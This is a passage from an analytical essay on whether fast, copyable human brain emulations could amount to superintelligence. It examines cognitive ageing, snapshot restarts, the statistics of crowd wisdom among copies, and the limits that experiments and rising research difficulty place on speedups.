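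The two sides also disagreed about the physicist Max Planck's remark that old scientific theories disappear only when their supporters die. One commenter took this as evidence that older scientists become rigid in a way that ageing cells don't easily explain. Another thought it was enough that older scientists learn new material more slowly and have careers invested in the old theory. An emulated physicist might avoid the slower learning, but it would still have a career invested in its theories, and after two hundred years it would have much more to lose by admitting a mistake.

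### Worn tissue or accumulated learning

An emulation can avoid mental decline if the cause is decaying tissue, but a faithful copy will still decline if the cause is how much the mind has learned.

*Biases and pitfalls that make answers difficult* summarises the standard picture of how abilities change with age. Vocabulary, general knowledge and other well-learned abilities improve until about 60 and then hold steady until about 80. But the speed at which people process new information falls steadily from about 20. *Recognition memory across the lifespan* explains that the psychologist Timothy Salthouse attributes most cognitive decline to a general slowing. A listener who needs longer to take in a sentence has less time to consider what it implies. Slow thinking may also leave fewer ideas available at once.

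An emulation would keep any mental slowness its original had when scanned, but it need not get slower. Running the whole emulation faster would not cure this slowness. It would think faster, but it would find a conversation no easier to follow if everyone else in it were sped up equally.

*The myth of cognitive decline* (2014), by Michael Ramscar and colleagues at the University of Tübingen, argues instead that older adults do worse on many tests because they have more memories to search. Computer models that kept learning showed similar changes in performance without any damage.

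Ramscar and Baayen, in *Cognitive decline?*, illustrate this with a test in which people memorise pairs of words. Pairs like "baby" and "cries" are easy to learn, while pairs like "obey" and "eagle" are hard and become harder with age. Psychologists usually take this as a sign that learning ability has declined. Ramscar and Baayen think that older people have had longer to learn that "obey" does not predict "eagle". They used billions of words of English to estimate how difficult each pair should be for someone with a given amount of experience. After they adjusted for this difficulty, the evidence of decline disappeared.

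In another of their simulations, a simulated 70-year-old took half a second longer to recognise a name than it had at 20, only because it had more information to process. If the delay kept growing at that rate, an emulation would take an extra five seconds after five hundred years, which would be inconvenient but would hardly amount to burnout.

Other researchers were sceptical. According to MindBlog's *The myth of cognitive decline with aging* (2014), the argument might apply to tasks involving words, but not to declines in attention or processing speed. Cognitive scientists told The New York Times that the work was unlikely to overturn a century of research. Neuroscientists also have some evidence that neural processing slows and the brain's structure changes with age. Ramscar and Baayen accept that decline can occur even in healthy ageing.

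Patrick Rabbitt, a psychologist who had studied ageing for decades, objected that the models made no allowance for forgetting. The Neurocritic's *Hot Topic* (2014) quotes his comparison with Homer Simpson's theory that every new thing he learns pushes something old out of his brain. If so, the memory store would stop growing once it was full, and searching it would stop getting slower. This matters much more over seven hundred years than over seventy, because even if Ramscar is right about people, the slowing might level off.

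It is difficult to test the two explanations against each other, because a person's tissue and experience grow older together. *Recognition Times for 54 Thousand Dutch Words* notes that older people's slower responses to words fit either one. The most useful comparisons are between people who differ in age or in knowledge, but not in both:

- Ramscar and Baayen point out that people who speak two languages respond more slowly on word tests than people who speak one, which suggests that knowledge has a cost.
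- In *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time*, people with larger vocabularies processed words more efficiently. The correlation was 0.49 after allowing for age, so in this test knowledge seemed to help.
- *Age-Related Differences in Lexical Access Relate to Speech Recognition in Noise* compared small groups of older and younger adults. Their vocabularies did not differ significantly, but the groups still differed in how quickly they could tell words from non-words.

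The vocabulary results count against Ramscar, though not decisively. Able people may both learn more words and process them faster, which would hide any slowing caused by knowing more. A vocabulary test also measures only a small part of what a person learns in a lifetime.

*Detection of Age-Related Cognitive Decline Over Short Time Frames* followed the same people over time and found that their best performance seemed to get slower from one year to the next, especially at older ages. Older participants also lost more of their gains from earlier practice, but they seemed to learn about as well as younger ones during a round of testing. The results fit Salthouse's explanation better than Ramscar's, and would be good news for emulations if the slowing comes from tissue.

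Hanson worries more about rigidity than speed, and the evidence on rigidity is less reassuring. According to *Prediction in the Aging Brain*, older adults have trouble unlearning associations that no longer apply, and this is at least partly separate from their slower processing. Nobody has shown that accumulated learning causes this trouble, but it is what we would expect if Hanson is right.

An emulation would therefore probably remain capable for longer than its original, but we can only guess how much longer, and Hanson describes the figure of a few centuries as a guess. Its surroundings might also matter. Ramscar and Baayen argue that people who spend most of their time in familiar places lose the context that separates one memory from another, so their memories blur even if their brains are healthy. An emulation that spent three hundred years in the same virtual office might be badly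 affected, but its builders could easily reduce the problem by varying its virtual surroundings.

### Restarting from a saved state

Engineers might not need to prevent wear at all. They can store an emulation as a file, so they can return to an earlier version of it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a way to use this:

1. Save the emulation's state regularly, and find out when it was working best.
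2. When a short task comes up, start a copy from that saved state.
3. Delete the copy when it finishes, and use the computer for a fresh copy with the next task.
4. If a job takes longer than the peak lasts, let one copy learn what the job requires, save its state again, and start copies from the new snapshot to do the job in short pieces.

People tire, get bored and lose concentration, and they do no work while they are asleep. A copy that starts rested and is stopped before it needs a break avoids these losses. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes.

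However, deleting a copy also deletes what it has learned. Suppose an emulation checks ten engineering reports an hour when fresh. If it runs continuously, it works eight hours a day at an average of 80% of that speed and checks 64 reports. Fresh copies run for an hour each would check 240 in the same 24 subjective hours, or 3.75 times as many. But suppose practice makes the emulation twice as fast after a year and four times as fast after five.

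| Way of working | Reports on the first day | Reports per day after one year | Reports per day after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One emulation running continuously | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Hourly copies of the original snapshot | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Hourly copies of the latest trained snapshot | 240 | 480 | 960 |

Copies of the original snapshot never improve, so after five years the tired but experienced emulation overtakes them. Copies of the latest trained snapshot are fresh and experienced. They depend on another emulation that keeps practising, but that trainee can supply snapshots for thousands of copies. At ten thousand times brain speed, it would finish five years of practice in under four and a half hours. It should sleep before each snapshot so that the copies don't start work tired.

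Hanson expects a smaller gain. Short-lived copies, which the book calls "spurs", would save a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their tasks. The lower figure fits Hanson's assumption that emulations would otherwise work perhaps twelve hours a day, since eliminating rest would then double their output. In the 2012 talk, Hanson gives the example of a plumber who makes a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor remembers a leisurely life with two hours of plumbing a day, although the plumber and the copies together spend nearly all their running time working.

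This all requires copies that accept deletion. Shulman expects people who care mainly about their own survival to try to escape it. Hanson thinks the people employers choose to copy would mostly be comfortable with deletion, and would see the choice to end a copy as "Do I want to remember this?"

Restarts are much less useful for research. Suppose a copy needs fifty minutes to read its predecessor's notes on a difficult problem. In an hour-long run, it would have ten minutes left for new work, and it would lack any half-formed idea its predecessor hadn't written down. It would do better to run for several weeks and tolerate some tiredness. A snapshot taken after it had mastered the problem would spare later copies the reading.

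No schedule of snapshots would remove the kind of wear that Hanson describes. Sleep cures tiredness without erasing what somebody learned that day, but if rigidity comes from learning, a snapshot that preserves a century of expertise also preserves a century of rigidity. The engineers could go back to the version from year sixty and let it read what its older self had written, but it would lack the skills and hunches of the last forty years as well as the bad habits. The Age of Em suggests the same treatment for depressed or lovesick emulations, whose managers would replace them with versions from before the trouble began.

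A fast emulation that can be restored from a saved state need not burn out permanently in a few weeks. But a problem that took ten thousand years of continuous thought would still need a long succession of minds, each continuing from the previous one's notes.

### Choosing whom to copy

Human workers vary enormously in ability, and employers today cannot all hire the best one, but with emulation they could. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most emulations would descend from "a few hundred humans", and that he himself was already too old to be one of them. The figure suggested in the 2012 talk was about 300 out of seven billion, or one person in 23 million, while the figure in the book is a thousand. Hanson expects these people to be very able, focused workaholics, comparable to Olympic medallists or heads of state.

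In a critical 2016 Econlib article about the book, the economist Bryan Caplan asks why employers wouldn't copy the humblest, most robot-like workaholics. They might for many jobs, so the most profitable emulations would not necessarily be the most brilliant. But somebody who never questions instructions may be a poor choice for discovering new physics.

Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, since scanning would destroy the brain and their skills would be useful immediately. He expects later scans to be of young people, who learn better and have longer before their minds become rigid. Training them would be cheap, because employers could train one copy and then duplicate it.

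Employers could also choose minds that last. Nobody has lived for two hundred years, so they couldn't identify these minds in advance, but a two-hundred-year trial at ten thousand times brain speed would take about a week. Minds might vary widely in how well they last, since older people already differ from one another more than younger people do on cognitive tests. *The myth of cognitive decline* reproduces this pattern in its simulations.

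Employers can only select for abilities that somebody has. If every physicist in the workforce were a copy of the best living physicist, the average physicist would be as good as the best one, but no better. Hanson accepts this limit and expects nearly all emulations to have minds within or close to the normal human range.

But the best performer today may not be the person with the most potential, since someone with a greater gift for physics may never have studied it. Employers could also train many copies of one promising person in different ways and keep the most successful. If the results followed a bell curve, the best of a thousand trainees would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Such selection could produce a better physicist than any now alive without changing the design of the brain, but each further gain would require far more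 trainees.

Copies could also outperform their originals by being more reliable. Suppose a mathematician has four good hours a day. Fresh copies from the best of those hours would give 24 good hours for each day of computing time, six times as many, even if no copy did better than the mathematician's best. Employers would have to check that the hour they saved was a good one. The mathematician may have solved a problem in that hour because it was easy or because the right idea happened to occur to them, and a copy started from the same state might perform no better than usual. Employers could test this by starting several copies from each candidate snapshot and giving them all the same new problems.

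A company with saved copies of the best person in every field would have a range of ability that no living person has. But its surgeon would only match the best human surgeon, which falls short of Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence, and its surgeon and physicist would still be separate people. One emulation could try to learn twenty-two professions at ten years each, but it would be 220 years older when it finished and might be too rigid to use them well. The company could instead train a separate copy of one gifted 25-year-old for each profession. The copies would all be young enough to work, but none would know what the others had learned, and they would share the original's blind spots.

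## What many copies of one mind can achieve together

A company that employed emulations could start a thousand copies of one gifted engineer, but the copies might not do as well as a thousand different engineers. Groups of people outperform individuals partly because they can split up the work, pool their judgements so that mistakes tend to cancel out, and think of different approaches. Copies could also split up the work, but their mistakes would be less likely to cancel out and they would probably think of fewer approaches, because they start with very few differences between them.

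To count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, the copies would also have to outperform existing organisations by a wide margin. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for AI, describing artificial superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans. It considers four routes to superintelligence, one of which is large collectives of AI agents.

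### Dividing up the work

According to *Superintelligence 5*, a collective is especially good at tasks it can split into parts and complete in parallel. A thousand copies of a lawyer could read a thousand files in the time one copy takes to read one. It hardly matters for this kind of task that the copies all think alike.

Other tasks are harder to split. Someone thinking ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Many projects also include steps that must wait for earlier results. If those steps make up a tenth of the work, even unlimited copies would finish at most ten times sooner than one copy. Copies working together also have to spend time telling one another what they have found.

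For these reasons, *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a single mind with enough speed could do anything a comparable group could. A possible exception is a group whose members differ in what they know and how they approach a problem, as people often do. But a fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. So for a crowd of copies, much as for one fast emulation, the question is how much variety a single mind can produce.

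### Averaging the errors of copies

In 1906 Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses from a competition to estimate the weight of an ox after slaughter. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198 (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*).

*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) explains why averaging guesses works. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 110 and 80. Their average is 95, which is closer than either guess. If they guess 110 and 120 instead, the average is 115 and the errors don't cancel. Averaging helps most when guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, but two copies of one mind are more likely than two different people to err on the same side.

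A formula shows how much this matters. If n copies each estimate something, the mean squared error of their average is:

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Here b is the bias that all the copies share, such as a tendency to guess too high. The variance σ² measures how much one copy's errors vary around that bias from question to question. The correlation ρ measures how closely two copies' errors vary together, and is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The part multiplied by σ² comes from adding the n copies' own variances (σ² each) to the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs (ρσ² each) and dividing by n².

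Suppose b = 3, σ = 4 and ρ = 0.5. One copy has a mean squared error of 9 + 16 = 25. As the number of copies grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero and the error approaches 9 + 16 × 0.5 = 17. In the original units, the typical error starts at 5 and never falls below about 4.1, however many copies there are.

The table compares copies with different people, assuming that everyone has the same bias b but that different people's remaining errors are unrelated.

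| Who makes the estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One copy | 25 |
| Two copies of one person | 21 |
| Ten copies of one person | 17.8 |
| Endless copies of one person | 17 |
| Two different people | 17 |
| Ten different people | 10.6 |
| Endless different people | 9 |

In this example, an unlimited number of copies of one person would do no better than two different people. In general, the copies are equivalent to 1/ρ different people, where ρ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 would make them equivalent to only 1.25 people.

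Copies would all give the same answer, a correlation of 1, if engineers started them from the same saved state, gave them the same inputs and used the same random numbers to simulate the brain's noise. A thousand of them would then be no more accurate than one. Different random numbers would produce some variation, and a month of different experiences would probably produce more.

### Majority votes

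Voting has a similar limit. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of eleven is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

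A secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another, but it doesn't make the voters' judgments fully independent. Voters also share evidence, concepts and methods, and may all be sitting in the same hot room, so if one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to have been misled too. Copies would share all of this, as well as their education, memories and brain.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* makes a related point about courts. Jurors all judge guilt from the same evidence. Adding jurors can make the majority more likely to interpret that evidence correctly, but it can't help if the evidence is misleading.

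Applying the theorem separately to each set of circumstances may make the votes independent, because it takes into account everything the voters have in common, but it doesn't ensure that larger groups do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some circumstances are so misleading that each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

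Suppose that 80% of questions are straightforward and a copy gets 70% of them right, while the other 20% are misleading and it gets only 30% of those right. One copy would then be right 62% of the time. A huge crowd of copies would get nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it would be right about 80% of the time, and adding more copies would not raise that further. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) proved a revised jury theorem with this kind of result, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

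Unanimous copies could be dangerously persuasive on misleading questions. A million copies of a doctor who ignores base rates might all agree that a patient with a positive test is almost certainly ill.

### Asking the same person twice

Psychologists have done something similar to polling copies of a person by asking one person the same question twice. In 2008 Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They unexpectedly asked one group for a second, different guess immediately, and asked another group for one three weeks later.

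In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) registered their plans and then repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven. The table gives the mean squared errors from both experiments.

| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no delay | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
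| Replication, no delay | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In every group, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, although the second guess was worse than the first. In the original experiment, the average had about 8% less error than the first guess when people guessed again immediately, and 18% less when they waited three weeks. Steegen and colleagues found reductions of 8% and 10% in their replication, so they did not confirm that waiting makes averaging more useful, at least when the average is compared with the first guess.

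Herzog and Hertwig tried to make people disagree with themselves. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events. About half then just guessed again. The others had to assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new guess from that perspective. Averaging the two guesses reduced the typical error by 0.3% for students who just guessed again and by 4.1% for those who argued against themselves. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's reduced it by 7.1%.

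White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found no advantage from the special instructions. Students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer about 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% in the other group. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median improvement, which was exactly zero for 29 of the 51 students without special instructions, partly because of these repeated answers. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, it fell by about five years in both groups. Herzog and Hertwig replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013). They accepted that the advantage depends on the measure, but saw nothing wrong with a measure that reflects people's reluctance to change their minds. An employer might get better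 estimates by telling some copies to argue against the others, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

### The casino contests

The largest test comes from a Dutch casino chain. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors could compete for a share of €100,000 by guessing how many small objects were in a transparent container. Van Dolder and van den Assem analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses. About 60,000 people in each contest guessed more than once.

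Averaging a person's guesses helped, but much less than averaging guesses from different people. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that averaging even an infinite number of guesses from one person would be only as accurate as averaging 1.6 to 2.1 guesses from different people. Some of that benefit came from people improving as they went along, and without this learning the figure was about 1.5.

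They divide each player's error into a bias that everyone shares, a bias peculiar to that player, and random noise. Averaging repeated guesses from one player removes only the noise. This is equivalent to the formula for copies, with ρ as the personal bias's share of the total variance. A value of 1.5 people corresponds to a ρ of about two thirds.

By the same formula, averaging your first guess with a second of your own gives 1 − ρ times the benefit of averaging it with someone else's. In the casino contests, a second guess from the same person was therefore worth about a third as much as a guess from another person. When players entered two guesses at once, the correlation was above 0.8, so the second was worth less than a fifth as much as another person's. When they waited several weeks, the correlation fell to about 0.5, and the second guess was worth about half as much. But players chose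 their own timing, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

### How well repeated guesses represent copies

Copies would differ from these players in ways that could raise or lower the correlation. A player who guesses again may remember the first guess and stay close to it. Copies that first hear the question after they start running would have no earlier guess to remember. But a person who waits several weeks comes back in a different mood, with different things in mind, while copies from one saved state start with the same mood and recent memories.

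In the best case, where errors come almost entirely from noise, copies of one mind could be as good as a crowd of different people. *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) describes a 1930s experiment in which Stroop asked people to rank identical-looking weights by heaviness, in some cases up to 50 times. Because the weights looked the same, nobody could remember an earlier ranking. The errors seem to have come almost entirely from noise, and averaging many rankings from one person improved accuracy as much as averaging rankings from different people.

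The same review reports that people with less working memory benefit more from averaging their own guesses, probably because each guess draws on a smaller sample of what they know. Averaging the answers of many copies might therefore partly overcome the limit on how much one mind can consider at once. If each copy thought of a few different facts, the average would reflect more of the original's knowledge than a single answer could.

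The casino results may overstate how useful copies would be for science or politics. Everyone in the contest saw the same container, so personal biases came mainly from differences in eyesight, geometry and understanding of the task. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect other problems to involve more sources of personal bias, which would make repeated guesses from one person even less useful than guesses from different people.

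### Whether varied approaches beat ability

Averaging and voting only combine answers the members already have. On a difficult problem, a group may also do better because one member can continue where another gets stuck. Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) and found that a team chosen at random from a diverse pool of problem solvers outperformed a team of the best individuals.

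In a simple version of the model, possible solutions lie on a ring and each has a random value. A solver has a few fixed jump lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11 places. It moves whenever a jump leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. Another member of the team then continues from there. A solver with different jump lengths may find something better, but an identical copy can't, because it has only the same jumps to try.

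Hong and Page argue that the best solvers in a large pool tend to be similar, so they get stuck in the same places. Their mathematical proof uses a limiting case in which the pool is so large that the team of top performers contains only copies of the single best solver. In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that people with different tools can achieve more by combining them than by using them separately.

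In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacks Hong and Page's work as a misuse of mathematics and calls its arguments "fundamentally flawed". One reason for doubt is that real teams of experts are not made up of identical people, as they are in the limiting case. Later simulations also showed that the result depends on assigning values to solutions at random. If nearby solutions have similar values, which is more realistic for many problems, teams of the best performers can do better, though diverse teams can regain the advantage when there are more methods to choose from. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

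Hong and Page therefore do not prove that a thousand copies of a genius would lose to a thousand varied but less able people. A less controversial lesson does apply to emulations: if one mind is stuck because it lacks a method, more copies with the same methods will probably get stuck too. Real copies would have a somewhat better chance than the solvers in the model, because their thinking is noisy and they can learn new methods.

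### Making the copies different

Copies that trained for different professions might also make different mistakes. In the worked example, cutting the correlation between the copies' errors from 0.5 to 0.2 would lower the error of an unlimited number of copies from 17 to 12.2. Nobody knows how far training could reduce the correlation. Ten years of chemistry would teach a copy new methods, but if the original hated admitting mistakes, the copy who became a chemist and the copy who became a lawyer might both still hate it.

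A more reliable solution is to emulate several people. With unlimited copies of each of k people, the error in the example is 9 + 8/k. It falls to 13 with two people, 9.8 with ten, and 9.03 with 300, the number of originals that Hanson once suggested. In an economy of emulations with a few hundred originals, the quirks shared by copies of the same person would hardly matter, provided that the originals differed from one another as much as the formula assumes. They might not, because employers who all wanted brilliant workaholics could end up choosing people with similar temperaments and training.

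It may also be worth copying people who are not the very best. According to *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, the average of many people's guesses typically outperforms even a person with a very good track record. A company that copied only the best forecaster would lose this advantage.

The remaining 9 in the example comes from the bias that everyone shares, and adding more copies or more originals would not reduce it. In the 2015 casino contest, the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 86% too high. The geometric mean suits guesses that vary by large multiples, and the ordinary average was much further off. Human organisations have the same weakness, so it does not make copies worse than people, but it would limit what even a very large and varied population of emulations could achieve by pooling opinions.

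Starting from the same mind can also be an advantage. An employer who trained copies of one person in different ways could pick the best trainee and, as Shulman proposes, also find out which methods work. With human pupils, researchers can never be sure whether a method worked better or its pupils were more able to begin with. Copies would begin equally able, so even small differences between methods would be easy to detect. Some methods might work only for that person, but an employer with a million copies would still find them valuable.

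### When checking is easier than finding

On many problems, unlike those discussed so far, the group can check which member is right. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes a minute with a pencil, but finding the two factors of 8,051 may take much longer. When answers are easy to check, a team does not need to average them, because only one member has to succeed.

Copies could be very effective at problems where the team can recognise and discard wrong answers, because only one copy needs to succeed. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with a hundred copies and 99% with five hundred.

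The benefit of more copies still depends on how correlated their failures are. A success rate of 1% could mean that a copy has a 1% chance of solving each problem. It could also mean that a copy always solves one problem in a hundred and can never solve the others, in which case five hundred copies would solve no more problems than one. Real problems probably lie between these extremes. More copies help when success depends on which idea happens to occur to one of them, but help much less when it depends on a concept the original never learned.

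The check also has to be independent of the copies, because a copy who reads a colleague's proof may miss the same gap the colleague missed. A program that verifies each step of a formal proof does not share the copies' blind spots, and neither does a laboratory experiment or a load test on a bridge. Copies should therefore do best in mathematics, programming and parts of engineering. A prediction about a war or a plan to reform a country's schools cannot be tested quickly, so the copies would have to fall back on pooling their opinions.

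### Shared aims and trust

Large human organisations spend much of their effort getting their members to work towards the same ends. Shulman argues that copies could do this much better, because every copy from a saved state begins with the same motives and loyalties. An employer could put some copies through psychological tests and staged temptations, inspect the software as they responded, and then use other copies from the same state with some confidence in how they would behave.

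Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group could cooperate where laws and contracts are too weak. For example, if a company developed a more productive emulation, ordinary customers would be tempted to make unlicensed copies, but a superorganism could trust its members not to copy themselves beyond the most profitable number.

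Shulman also describes how two rival states could enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to a joint inspection team, and any member could raise the alarm if it found a violation. Unlike human inspectors, the copies would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they would forget what they had seen and could not use it to help their own side attack.

Copies of the same person don't necessarily have the same aims. If two copies of a selfish person both want to own the same house, their interests conflict even though their personalities are identical. Shulman's argument therefore depends on choosing or training people who care about the group. Shulman adds that even someone who cares only about their own future selves has a reason to encourage such concern for the group. If A makes two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both, A will usually want B and C to care equally about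 each other.

Trust among copies also carries risks. An argument or a bribe that wins over one copy may win over all of them, so an enemy who found one weakness could corrupt a whole department. Copies may also be too easily convinced by one another's reasoning, because they would have reasoned the same way.

Keeping copies trustworthy also conflicts with making them different. Copies' values may change as they have different experiences. Shulman would prevent this by regularly restarting them from a saved state, but a copy that lasts only a few days cannot spend ten years becoming a different kind of expert. An organisation could use short-lived copies for security and accounting, and let others live long enough to develop their own ideas, but it would have to supervise the long-lived ones much as companies supervise people.

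## How much fast copies would discover

Unaltered human brains have produced all of today's science and technology, and they would presumably go on discovering things for centuries. The best argument that speed and copying are enough for superintelligence is that a large population of fast emulations could do those centuries of research in a few years. They could then quickly invent anything that a human civilisation could eventually invent, perhaps including a better kind of mind.

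A lone emulation might grow rigid after two centuries, but a population of emulations can replace old minds with fresh scans. It can also include people with different training and temperaments, so it need not depend on one person's ideas. The argument doesn't require any of them to be more intelligent than a gifted human.

This is also why Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. *Superintelligence 5* says all three have the same "indirect reach", so if emulations could not do something, they might build a system that could.

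Chalmers thinks speed and numbers might come close to superintelligence even if human brains were already near the limit of good design. In a reply to critics, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He suggests the gap between that being and us would be at least as large as that between a human and a dog. But to fit five years into a second, the being would have to think about 160 million times faster than a person. It would also have to build factories in that second, because most of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

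### Waiting for the world

Suppose a researcher spends a share p of a project thinking and the rest waiting for something outside, such as a chemical reaction, a delivery or a patient's recovery. An emulation with a speedup of S does the thinking S times faster but waits as long as anyone else. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − p) + p/S years, so research goes faster by a factor of:

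1/((1 − p) + p/S)

If p is 0.9 and S is 1,000, the project takes 0.1 + 0.0009 years, about a tenth of the original time. Even an infinitely fast emulation could not make the project more than ten times faster.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Research pace at 5 times brain speed | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 91 | 100 |
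| 99.9% | 5.0 | 500 | 999 |

At high speeds, less waiting raises a researcher's output much more than extra speed does. A researcher who spends 10% of the time waiting when working at normal brain speed gains almost nothing by going from a thousand times that speed to a million. At a thousand times brain speed, cutting that share from 10% to 1% makes the researcher about nine times more productive.

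The share of research time spent waiting varies greatly between fields. A pure mathematician has little to wait for, while a biologist who studies ageing in mice has to wait for the mice to age. Building things takes time too. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments have to run in real time on subjects that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as the weather, living organisms, economies and societies.

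The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen goes further and treats contact with the world as essential to intelligence, so a mind without a body would lack something crucial. Chalmers replies that builders can give an artificial mind a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain. Simulating the surroundings would take more computing power, but it answers the objection about intelligence fairly well, because an emulation with a virtual office and colleagues has most of what a human theorist has.

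Simulation is a weaker answer for discovery, because a simulated laboratory obeys rules that programmers wrote. An experiment there can reveal surprising consequences of those rules, but not that the rules are wrong. For example, to find out whether a new drug damages the liver, somebody eventually has to test it on a real one.

Emulations would probably reduce the waiting by changing how they worked. At a thousand times brain speed, a researcher has about a year to think while a cell culture grows overnight, and could use that time to design the next experiment much more carefully or learn more from old data. A team could also run a hundred versions of an experiment at once, if it could afford the equipment. So the factor of ten may be too low for a field that has had time to adjust. Mathematics and software would still move far ahead of medicine.

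### More researchers or faster ones

Adding researchers has a different drawback. In a crowded field, people repeat one another's work and spend much of their time keeping up with it. Copies of one person would also tend to get stuck in the same places. A simple way to represent this is to say that output grows as the number of researchers N to the power λ (lambda):

output = N^λ

A thousand researchers produce a thousand times as much as one if λ is 1, but only about 32 times as much if λ is 0.5. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, used here to compare adding researchers with speeding them up. One emulation running at a thousand times brain speed needs roughly as much computing power as a thousand running at normal speed. The next table multiplies the two formulas together to show how much research different divisions of that computing power would produce, compared with one researcher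 at normal speed. It assumes that every emulation has its own equipment.

| Emulations | Speedup | Output if 90% of research is thinking | Output if 99% is thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 10 | 100 | 29 | 159 |
| 100 | 10 | 53 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 32 | 32 |

With these numbers, the thousand slow copies do better than the single fast one unless thinking makes up more than about 97% of the work. A mixture does better than either. The slow copies would finish many projects, but each would take about as long as it does now, a disadvantage that the table leaves out.

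Nobody knows the true value of λ for science. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued that it is close to zero. By this commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter blamed limited attention, arguing that scientists can read only so many papers and mostly read the ones that others already cite.

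Another reader, who had done experiments on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought scientists had already solved the easy problems. The first graphene experiment was fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking large, perfect sheets of different materials, attaching wires in exact positions and then destroying the material under the stack. The first reader's figures also seem to imply that science would keep up its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, which this reader doubted.

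If scientists' attention is what limits discovery, extra copies of an emulation would add little, but speed would still help because a faster scientist could read more papers. If instead the remaining problems are harder, they will be harder for both fast emulations and large groups of them.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tried to measure how quickly research gets harder. According to Genewein and colleagues, Bloom's team found that output per researcher typically falls as a field matures. The chip industry, for example, now needs about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

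A rough calculation shows how much a trend like this would slow a population of emulations. Suppose that transistor numbers double every two years and that the 18-fold rise took 44 years, or 22 doublings. Each doubling then took about 14% more work than the one before. Suppose also that emulations increase the research effort a thousandfold and keep it there. If the work got no harder, they would complete the next fifty doublings, which would normally take a century, in about five weeks. If each doubling instead took 14% more work than the last, those fifty would take about ten years, and the fifty after that would take more than 7,000 years.

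Chips would reach physical limits long before then, and other fields may get harder more slowly. But wherever difficulty grows exponentially, a single large increase in effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Human science has kept advancing partly because the number of scientists kept growing, and a population of emulations would have to keep growing too.

Genewein and colleagues think artificial researchers could multiply easily enough to make up for the rising difficulty. A company could run 18 or 20 times as many within hours if it took chips from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones. Their argument is about AI, and each emulation would need far more chips. They also limit it to the thinking part of research, since extra researchers would still have to run experiments.

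### An economy that doubles every month

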